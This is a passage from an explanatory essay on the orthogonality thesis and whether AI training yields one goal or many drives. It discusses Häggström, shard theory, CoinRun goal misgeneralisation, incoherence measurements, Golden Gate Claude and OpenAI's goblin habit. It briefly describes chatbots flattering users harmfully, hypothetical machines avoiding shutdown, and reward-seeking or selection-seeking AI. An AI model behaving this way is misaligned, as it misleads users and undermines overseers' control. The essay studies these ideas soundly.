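The bribery argument supports what Arbital calls the strong form of the thesis, that a mind with a strange goal need not be any more complicated, or any worse at thinking, than the goal itself demands. In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was less sure. He pointed out that even a stupid search can succeed with enough computing power, so what matters is whether a mind could pursue any goal efficiently. Even if the agent only had to be half as efficient as its rivals, he thought the thesis was very likely true but 99% confidence was much too high. He also thought that if the thesis failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. Goals that depend only on an agent's sensory input, for example, might be easier to maintain than goals about other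 people's welfare. The thesis could therefore be false without intelligent machines having to want what we want.

### Knowing and wanting

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, and that a desire is always needed as well. Two people can both believe it will rain, but the one who enjoys getting wet may leave her umbrella at home. In a line that Arbital quotes, Hume wrote that a person could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger without going against reason. If he was right, a machine built to make paperclips could learn every fact about them, including how little people care about them, and still have no desire to do anything else. Many people feel that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that paperclips are pointless and stop making them, but this assumes that realising something can change what an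 agent wants.

Other philosophers disagree with Hume and think that truly believing an act is wrong gives a person some motivation not to do it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if they are right. A much stronger desire might outweigh that motivation, as when a smoker who sincerely believes she should stop lights another cigarette. Or a machine might be enormously intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate in this way. It might even work so differently from us that it had nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, yet still steered events towards a goal. Anyone who wants to refute the thesis has to rule out all of these possibilities.

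The answer also depends on whether intelligence means only skill at getting what one wants or also requires rational preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Offered a choice between having a tooth out on Wednesday with a slightly sore jaw and having it out on Tuesday in agony, he chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. For instance, he might call the dentist early and check that no public holiday will move the appointment to Wednesday.

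Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational. His argument requires only that the man could still be intelligent, since Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. We could instead define intelligence so that it requires reasonable goals. The paperclip maximiser would then not count as intelligent, but it would still be just as good at designing factories.

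Arbital concedes a weakness in the argument from the number of possible minds, which seems to support the conclusion that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 as well as it supports the conclusion that such a mind could want anything. The arguments from planning are less vulnerable to this objection. Faulty arithmetic would make a mind order the wrong amount of wire, miscount its stock, and do worse at almost any task, whereas wanting paperclips need not lead it to make any false prediction.

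### Do complex minds need complex motives?

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on the site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski rejected the orthogonality thesis. He thought complex minds were likely to have complex motivations, and that this "may be part of what it even means to be intelligent". He predicted that a real paperclip maximiser would spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling about them on the internet. He also recalled a cartoon in which a robot stares at its hands in despair after learning that its inventor built it to pass the butter.

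*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, grants that a highly intelligent system probably needs a complex understanding of the world and complex plans, but denies that its goal has to be complex too. The reply compares such a system to a firm that tries to maximise its net present value, roughly the total of its future profits with later ones counting for less. Thousands of people can be busy with tax law, packaging and staff canteens in pursuit of that one goal. An agent that compared writing poetry with building a factory by the expected number of paperclips would build the factory, however well somebody argued for the poetry.

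The firm shows how a simple standard can lead to complicated behaviour. It is weaker evidence about minds, because the people who do the firm's thinking also want promotions, friends and leisure. We can't tell from the firm whether anything could do that work without such motives.

Cegłowski also described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did little except lie around, smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. He was warning against assuming that an intelligent machine will be ambitious. MIRI replied that humans aren't maximizers. It accepted that we might build machines with limited ambitions, but warned that "as much as possible" is easier to specify than laziness. The roommate is a fair objection to the view that intelligence brings a desire to conquer the galaxy. But his example fits the orthogonality thesis better than it counts against it, because he used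 a brilliant mind for something most brilliant people would consider a waste of time.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives a more detailed reason to think that intelligence requires many values. He starts from the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. Animals cope because what they value determines what they notice. A grazing deer ignores most of the forest but looks up when a twig cracks. People also have many values, often inconsistent ones, and which values matter most to them depends on the situation.

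Heylighen thinks that a machine with only one standard would lose this guidance. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of problems, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. It would also have to consider every remedy for each problem and how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would make rust a problem. He concludes that a machine pursuing only one goal could succeed only in a very small niche.

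A mind with a single goal may not need to work out every consequence of its actions, since chess programs play to win without examining every sequence of moves. They estimate how promising a position is and look further only where it seems worthwhile. The estimate may depend on thousands of features, such as whether the king is exposed, but each feature is there because it helps to predict who will win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to watch for termites because termites had reduced the number of paperclips it made. It would need only a good plan, not the perfect one, which an agent with many values could not find either.

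Heylighen's argument still has some force outside games. A chess program's developers can see within hours whether its rules of thumb helped it win, and correct them. An agent whose goal lay centuries away would rarely get such clear feedback, and would have to rely on rules of thumb that nobody had tested against the goal. It would need many of them to act sensibly. So a working paperclip maximiser would probably be complex internally, even if its only goal was to make paperclips.

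### Would it reconsider its goal?

Müller and Cannon accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, but doubt it for general intelligence like our own. They are criticising a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, which combines the thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent, meaning far better than people in virtually all domains, and escape our control. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, but when we imagine a superintelligent AI, we imagine more of the general intelligence we have, and people can reflect on their ends. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing, and give it up.

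Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier has to work out how to carry out an order and stay alive. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program that deals only with the board is like a very good foot soldier, and endangers nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They ask why a machine that can do this couldn't take a slightly wider view and reflect on whether winning matters. They imagine a greatly improved Go program, and find it arbitrary that, on the standard argument, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but never thinks that it is better to keep a promise than to break one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

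Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, but would judge them by its current goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Changing its goal would lead to fewer, so it keeps the goal. Häggström describes an unusual case in which it would change. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser rewrites its own goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal and from then on cares about ecosystems.

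The general in the army example fits Häggström's view rather well. She gives up the battle to help win the war, but never wonders whether she should fight for the other side. A machine could similarly be very flexible about everything except its final goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did so had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to make paperclips. This is nearly true by definition, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind. He also concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent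 mind would be moved to act on.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people do revise their goals, but this shows only that a general intelligence can do so, not that every one must. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that history contains examples of intelligent people who threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals. Müller and Cannon also observe that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. A father might give up a career because he misses his children, for example, but a mind with only one goal would have no other goal to weigh against it.

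Even a mind with every reason to keep its goal might find this difficult as its understanding of the world changed. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that its goal would put it at a disadvantage. It would have to keep translating between its latest physics and the human idea of a paperclip. If it could make clips a few atoms long, for example, it would have to decide whether they counted, even though they could never hold paper. Rivals without this burden might outcompete it, which would be a reason to expect few such minds to survive where there was competition. This would matter less for a mind that had no rivals.

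### People with one ruling passion

Someone with a single overriding passion may be the nearest human equivalent of a paperclip maximiser. Häggström suggests a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next dose. The addict may plan the theft skilfully, and knowing that it is wrong doesn't stop him. But many addicts also desperately want to quit, so they have at least one goal that opposes the main one.

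The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős is a happier example. For much of his life he had no permanent home and travelled from one colleague to the next, doing mathematics for most of his waking hours. But he also ate, slept and was devoted to his mother, and we know of no human with only one final goal.

Eating and sleeping do not by themselves prove that a person has several goals. Someone who cared only about mathematics would still eat, because they would need to stay alive to prove theorems. To tell whether people eat only as a means to something else, we need cases where eating or drinking serves no further purpose. For example, people drink sugar-free cola because they like the taste, even though it contains almost no energy. A machine that cared only about paperclips would keep its batteries charged, but it would have no reason to enjoy a kind of charging that gave it almost no energy.

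People with a ruling passion show that one aim can dominate an intelligent mind for decades, but they have other aims too. That is not good evidence that a mind with only one aim is impossible, because people like Erdős inherited drives such as hunger and the need for sleep from ancestors who could not do mathematics.

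## Does training produce one goal or many drives?

A mind with a single simple goal may be possible, as the orthogonality thesis implies, but training might hardly ever produce one. Developers of modern AI reward some kinds of behaviour and then find out what goals the training has produced, whereas a programmer writes a utility function directly into a planner.

Evolution is the oldest process of this kind, and it favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, meaning that genes spread when the animals that carried them left more surviving offspring or helped their relatives to do so. Hardly anyone wants that. People want food, sex, status, friends and rest, and many of them use contraception.

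### Why squirrels hoard nuts

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, uses a squirrel to explain the mismatch. A squirrel that understood winter, starvation and mating could store nuts so that it would live to have offspring in spring. But planning like that takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive the winter long before they could have had one. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, so the urge spread. Today's squirrels hoard because they want to hoard, and they may not know that it will feed them later. They aren't very good at it either. In the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels left upwards of 70% of the nuts they hid unrecovered, apparently because they forgot where most of them were.

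Our taste for sugar has a similar history. Sweet foods were usually nourishing, and it was much easier for genes to connect a sensor on the tongue to pleasure than to give an animal the concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to make sweets.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from AI training. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its score. This strengthens whatever improves the score most easily, which may not be what the developers intended. For example, training has often rewarded chatbots for flattering people, and some now seem to have something like an urge to flatter, even when the user is losing touch with reality and flattery does harm. Such an urge could develop because being helpful and getting people to say that you are helpful earned much the same rewards in training.

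Yudkowsky and Soares think training is unlikely to give an AI a single tidy goal, like that of a paperclip maximiser. The AI would probably pick up many shallow drives on its way to superintelligence, they argue, and end up with a messy set of goals that nobody intended. It would resemble us in having many goals, though they expect those goals to look pointless and alien to us.

### Is training an AI like evolution?

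In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that we can learn almost nothing about AI from evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Evolution changes genes, the genes build a brain, and the brain does the learning. At a cautious two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes, and death wipes out everything the brain learned except what it passed on through culture. Evolution doesn't correct a teenager's brain when the teenager starts to care more about guitars than about having children, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself at every step.

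Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are separate "training runs", rather than a single system trained in one environment and deployed in another. A child today grows up in the modern environment, tastes ice cream, enjoys it and learns to want it. Pope attributes the differences between ancient and modern humans to their different experiences.

This weakens evolution as a guide to how far an AI's behaviour will drift once people start using it. It has less effect on the simpler point that a process which selects for one thing can produce creatures that want many others. Pope prefers a comparison with how people come to want things within a lifetime, but he recommends it only weakly, noting in a footnote that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

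Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and instead uses a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each human to have high genetic fitness but cannot make them want it. So she gives them a brain that learns and innate drives, such as a dislike of injury and a liking for sweet things, then tests the design in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring video game landscapes without leaving the house.

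Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out and most of them still want children. Byrnes replies that this depends on exactly what she wanted, but that she would certainly be surprised. He concedes that AI developers have an advantage over her, because they can watch their systems at work, while she was away for 100,000 years. He still leans towards pessimism, because an AI that keeps inventing new technology will keep facing choices that nobody has tested it on.

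Ev had one aim, and the practical way to achieve it was to install many drives. A developer who wants a good assistant, and so rewards correct code, politeness and short answers, is in much the same position.

### How a reward could become a want

Pope and another researcher, Alex Turner, have proposed shard theory to explain how this happens. They meant it first of all as a theory of people. On their view, the genome sets up a brain that learns to predict what it will sense next, along with some simple circuits that issue a reward when, say, the tongue detects sugar. Each reward strengthens whatever computations the brain was running just before. They think the genome contains no description of friendship or money.

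*Shard theory*, a later essay on whether the theory is true of humans, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The first reward might strengthen only grabbing a juice pouch that the baby can already see. Later rewards strengthen moving around to find the pouch, and then working out where it might be. By then the baby has a small piece of machinery for getting juice, which Pope and Turner call a shard. It becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it.

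An adult has a great many shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend smiling at you. The smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. Over time this becomes a tendency to seek out friends, which influences you more at a party than when you are working on a spreadsheet. Things that predict a reward can also become rewarding. A dog that hears the same sound before every treat comes to like the sound, so it can end up wanting things very different from the taste of food.

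The theory does not easily explain some animal behavior. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and ran away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight back to the sprayer. They had only had bad experiences with it, so no reward could have strengthened their interest in it. Pope suggests that the rat's brain learns what predicts a salty taste, and that an inherited mechanism makes those things attractive when the body seems to lack salt. On this account, genes do more than determine what is rewarding, and a machine would have no such mechanism unless somebody built one.

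The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objected that twins raised apart tend to share many preferences. Pope answered that he isn't claiming people are blank slates. As a first guess, he would attribute any behavioural trait half to genes and half to environment. He thinks the genes work mostly through the reward circuits, so someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will learn to love sweets.

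If shard theory is right, we can't infer what an agent wants from what its trainers rewarded. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward alone over pizza alone. An agent can earn plenty of reward without having that preference. Most people who enjoy pizza would not accept an injection that produced the same pleasure instead. Pope similarly said that, so far as GPT-4 has goals, predicting the next word well is not among them, even though the first stage of its training rewarded that.

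*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do produce agents that aim at reward. Turner later added a note that his essay concerns methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with. By contrast, a program that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the most is aiming at reward in a fairly plain sense.

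Varied training could also produce a single motive. The tasks may have nothing in common except that success at each earns a reward, so an AI that wanted only reward would do well at all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives of this sort. An AI might care only about the reward its current action will bring, or it might want developers to select it for use and be willing to give up reward to achieve this.

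### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case for the power of a single reward. Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence, and all the abilities that go with it, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They too use the example of a squirrel, which has to recognise nuts, remember where it put them and keep them from other squirrels if it is to eat as much as possible. They think the same pressure could produce language, social intelligence and imitation in a machine, and that a powerful enough learner could become a general intelligence through trial and error.

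This is a claim about abilities, so it doesn't imply that the squirrel has a single goal. Two squirrels could find, bury and guard nuts equally well, one because it wanted to avoid starving in January and the other because it liked burying things. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that drives an agent's learning from the states that the agent tries to bring about. A machine that stops learning when its developers release it has only the second kind of goal from then on. People keep learning all their lives, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

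Many abilities don't imply many goals either, since a paperclip maximiser would learn any skill that helped it make paperclips.

A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for giving agents several separate reward scores. A kitchen robot might have one score for cleanliness and another for not scalding anyone. With a single score, its designers have to decide in advance how to weigh cleanliness against burns. Either way, the designers choose what to reward, but the robot may still learn to pursue something else.

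### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have watched this happen in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the goal its trainers intended does not.

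An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so the success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Fairly small changes to the training levels were enough to produce the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes agents that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level and then went for coins anywhere. The reward was the same in all these experiments, but in the changed levels an agent could run right and miss the coin.

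In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had been useful only for opening chests, much as a miser comes to love money.

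One reward can even produce different stand-ins for the goal in different parts of the same agent. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how well things were going. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, and having a coin in view made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the places with the highest estimates would have stopped there, but this one passed through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. Training had tied the estimates to the wall and the moves to going right, instead of tying either to the coin.

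An agent that runs confidently to the wrong place is different from one that blunders about, and Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to tell them apart. They compare how likely an observed path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it came from a device following fixed rules. If we start out thinking these equally likely, then

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

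Here τ is the path, p_agt(τ) is its probability averaged over the goals an agent might have, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over possible devices. In a small maze, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position scored 0.9999. A path from a program that had memorised a route and got stuck when started elsewhere scored about 0.07. So a machine can have a definite goal that nobody gave it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside such toy settings.

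These agents learned without human examples, but they are very simple, and a CoinRun level contains few things to pursue. They are good evidence that a reward doesn't determine what an agent will pursue, but they don't show whether a general intelligence would end up with a few drives or hundreds.

### Steady aims or a hot mess?

A language model has far more room for competing tendencies than an agent in CoinRun. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent things behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank various animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This may reflect the judges' knowledge as much as any real difference in coherence, since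 we know a lot more about the mixed motives of a famous person than about those of an ant.

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a more direct test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same question again and again, usually at least 30 times, to see whether their mistakes were consistent. They split the errors in a way that statisticians have long used:

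error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 10, 14, 10 and 14. Its average answer is 12, which is off by 2, so bias² is 4. Each answer is 2 away from that average, so the variance is also 4. The error, meaning the average squared distance from the right answer, is 8. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 4/8, or 0.5. A model that always answered 14 would score 0, like someone steadily pursuing the wrong goal. One whose answers scattered evenly around 10 would score 1. (For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

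Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

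The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

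Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One reason they give is that small errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces the variance, but an AI acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. They also observe that systems which steadily pursue a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time. This is another counting argument, and we can infer little from it about models that companies train hard to finish long tasks.

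Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a model's error falls from 20, of which 10 is variance, to 4, of which 3 is variance. The model has become much steadier, but its incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

A model can also give inconsistent answers while pursuing a consistent aim, just as a student who guesses differently each time at a chemistry question may want to pass the exam every time. Each test repeats a single question, so a model with dozens of context-bound drives could get a perfect score for coherence if the same drive determined its answer each time. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that consistent errors would dominate where such a mismatch exists. The models they tested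 date from 2025 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones. The study is decent evidence that those models' failures on hard tasks were often erratic, but it doesn't show whether the models had one goal, many or none.

### Can a fixation sit beside general ability?

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic deliberately made a language model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found millions of "features" inside Claude 3 Sonnet, patterns of activity that each correspond to a concept, and one of them responded to mentions and pictures of the bridge. They strengthened this feature and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model told people with $10 to spend that they should drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When someone asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross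 its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

The model could still give spending advice, write a story and think of names, so a narrow fixation can exist alongside a wide range of abilities. But the fixation probably weakens some of them. In *Steering language model refusal with sparse autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues turned up a different feature, one connected with refusing requests. The further they turned it up, the lower the model scored on factual recall and reasoning, and the drop did not come from refusing to answer the test questions. However, forcing one feature up is a crude way to create a fixation, and a mind that acquired one in training might not be impaired in the same way.

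OpenAI produced a milder fixation by accident. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later traced most of these mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins almost eighty times as often as other responses.

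A reward meant to encourage a playful style led OpenAI's models to mention goblins and gremlins more often. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem without one. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the models' own writing then went into later training data and reinforced the habit. Shard theory would predict a tendency tied to the situations in which it was rewarded, and the goblins were indeed most common with the Nerdy personality. But they also appeared well beyond it, which shows that a drive can spread outside the context where it started.

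OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The company added an instruction to limit it in Codex, its programming tool.

Neither model behaved like a paperclip maximiser. Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the bridge, as a person might keep humming a tune stuck in their head, but Anthropic does not describe it making plans on the bridge's behalf. The goblins were a habit of speech in models that still answered questions and wrote code.

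## Would it think in the same concepts as we do?

A machine with very strange goals might sort the world into much the same categories as we do, mainly because all minds face the same world and have limited time, space and materials. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would want nothing that people want, but it would still have to know about wire, furnaces and the people who might switch it off.

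Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used this argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) to predict that people could talk to aliens if the aliens wanted to cooperate. His reasoning applies equally to machines. He called his arguments very weak, but they are still the clearest case for resemblance.

### Objects, causes and numbers

Minsky's economics principle is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, because its resources are limited. If a scene can have or lack each of 50 features, there are about a quadrillion possible scenes. A mind that remembered each scene as a whole would almost never see the same one twice, so it could rarely reuse what it had learned. If it divides the scene into a dog, a gate and a road, it can use what it knows about other dogs. An idea of causes helps it work out which of its actions will change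 what, and an idea of goals lets it break a hard problem into easier ones.

Minsky thought that human grammar reflects our tendency to look for a cause behind every change. For example, we say "it will soon start to rain", and supply an "it" to do the raining. He also thought that any general intelligence must be able to treat a finished thought as a single part of a new one, just as a sentence can contain another sentence.

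Marvin Minsky's sparseness principle is that searches through simple processes keep finding the same few ideas. It came from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out Turing machines, starting with the simplest. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols according to a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

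Minsky concluded that a growing mind would come across counting early, and would find ordinary arithmetic long before anything that merely resembled it. Arithmetic is hard to alter slightly. Suppose we leave out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 must equal something else, say 5, which makes 5 an even number, and 7 and 9 as well. Once we have fixed all the resulting inconsistencies, we have only given the old numbers new names. Minsky's explanation is that a few short rules have an enormous number of consequences, and there aren't enough short sets of rules to produce every slightly different set of consequences.

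This is a good reply to anyone who expects alien concepts simply because the space of possible minds is so large. A mind that tries simple ideas first will never reach most of that space. But the experiment used only one kind of machine, which works on strings of symbols and can easily make a string longer. Arithmetic is also the only example Minsky works out. He suspected that objects, causes and goals were similar, but did not find them among his Turing machines.

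Minsky expected the principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warned that we can't judge how simple a concept is by how easy it feels. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes a great deal of machinery in the brain. He allowed that his arguments might hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world, and that we might not understand what more advanced aliens cared about. This limit matters more for AI than for aliens, since a machine that people build need not go through those early stages.

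### Crows, apes and octopuses

If the world pushes minds towards certain concepts, animals that evolved intelligence independently should share some of them. The ancestors of crows and apes diverged about 320 million years ago. The octopus lineage split from theirs well over 500 million years ago, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a small worm-like animal.

New Caledonian crows trim twigs into hooks and use them to pull grubs out of wood. Chimpanzees strip the leaves from stems and fish for termites. Some octopuses in Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed and shelter in them later. These animals all use objects as means to an end, which is roughly what the economics principle predicts.

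Inherited routines can produce impressive behaviour too. Minsky pointed out that no oriole could learn to build its nest without the machinery its genes build in its brain. New problems are therefore a better test. In laboratories, crows have dropped stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach, and octopuses have learned to unscrew jars. It is hard to see how either animal could do this without tracking objects and how its actions affect them.

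How separate these cases are depends partly on how the brains evolved. Mammals have a neocortex with six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. But *Conscious birds* reports that researchers used polarised light to trace the direction of nerve fibres and found layers and columns in birds as well, though only in the areas that handle the senses. According to *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, birds and mammals also inherited many of the same types of brain cell but arranged them very differently. Biologists still disagree about which parts of the two brains correspond.

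Crows and apes therefore evolved their intelligence separately, but partly from the same biological materials, so a crow is not a fully independent case for the purposes of Bayes' theorem. An octopus is closer to being one. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and it usually lives alone and dies within a few years, so it can solve problems without a long childhood or a family to learn from.

Other abilities have not recurred. No other animal is known to have a language in which one sentence can contain another, or to build up knowledge over centuries as people do. Even arithmetic, Minsky's best example, is only partly shared. Crows and monkeys can learn to pick the picture with more dots, but they do it by estimating, so they tell 4 from 8 much more easily than 7 from 8. Exact counting with no upper limit seems to be a human invention, and some human languages have no words for exact numbers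 beyond the first few.

The simplest Turing machines count exactly, whereas brains seem to have made estimates before they could count exactly. Brain cells are noisy, which may make rough estimates easier than exact counts. So which ideas are simple depends partly on the machinery used to find them, and a computer's machinery is very different from a brain's.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

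Unlike crows, apes and octopuses, DeepMind's program AlphaZero never had to find food or avoid being eaten. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a network filled with random numbers, and became far better than any human without seeing a human game.

AlphaZero was a useful subject for *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) because it had not learned from material that people made. Researchers had already found human concepts inside networks that sort photographs or process language, but those networks had learned from such material.

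AlphaZero's network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game. To look for a human concept, McGrath and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, a list of numbers z, in up to 100,000 positions. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe:

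estimate = w · z + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. If the probe can estimate king safety, for example, in positions it has not seen before, the network's activity must contain information about it. As a check, McGrath and colleagues ran the same test on the raw position and on an untrained network.

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose older versions evaluated positions by rules that people had written, and added 116 of their own. Many of these concepts appeared in AlphaZero, at least in part. For much of the list, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million, and then improved quickly. Their 2021 preprint also examined which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Early in training, the main predictor was material, the total value of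 each side's pieces. King safety and mobility, meaning how freely the pieces can move, became important only later. A second training run developed in a very similar way.

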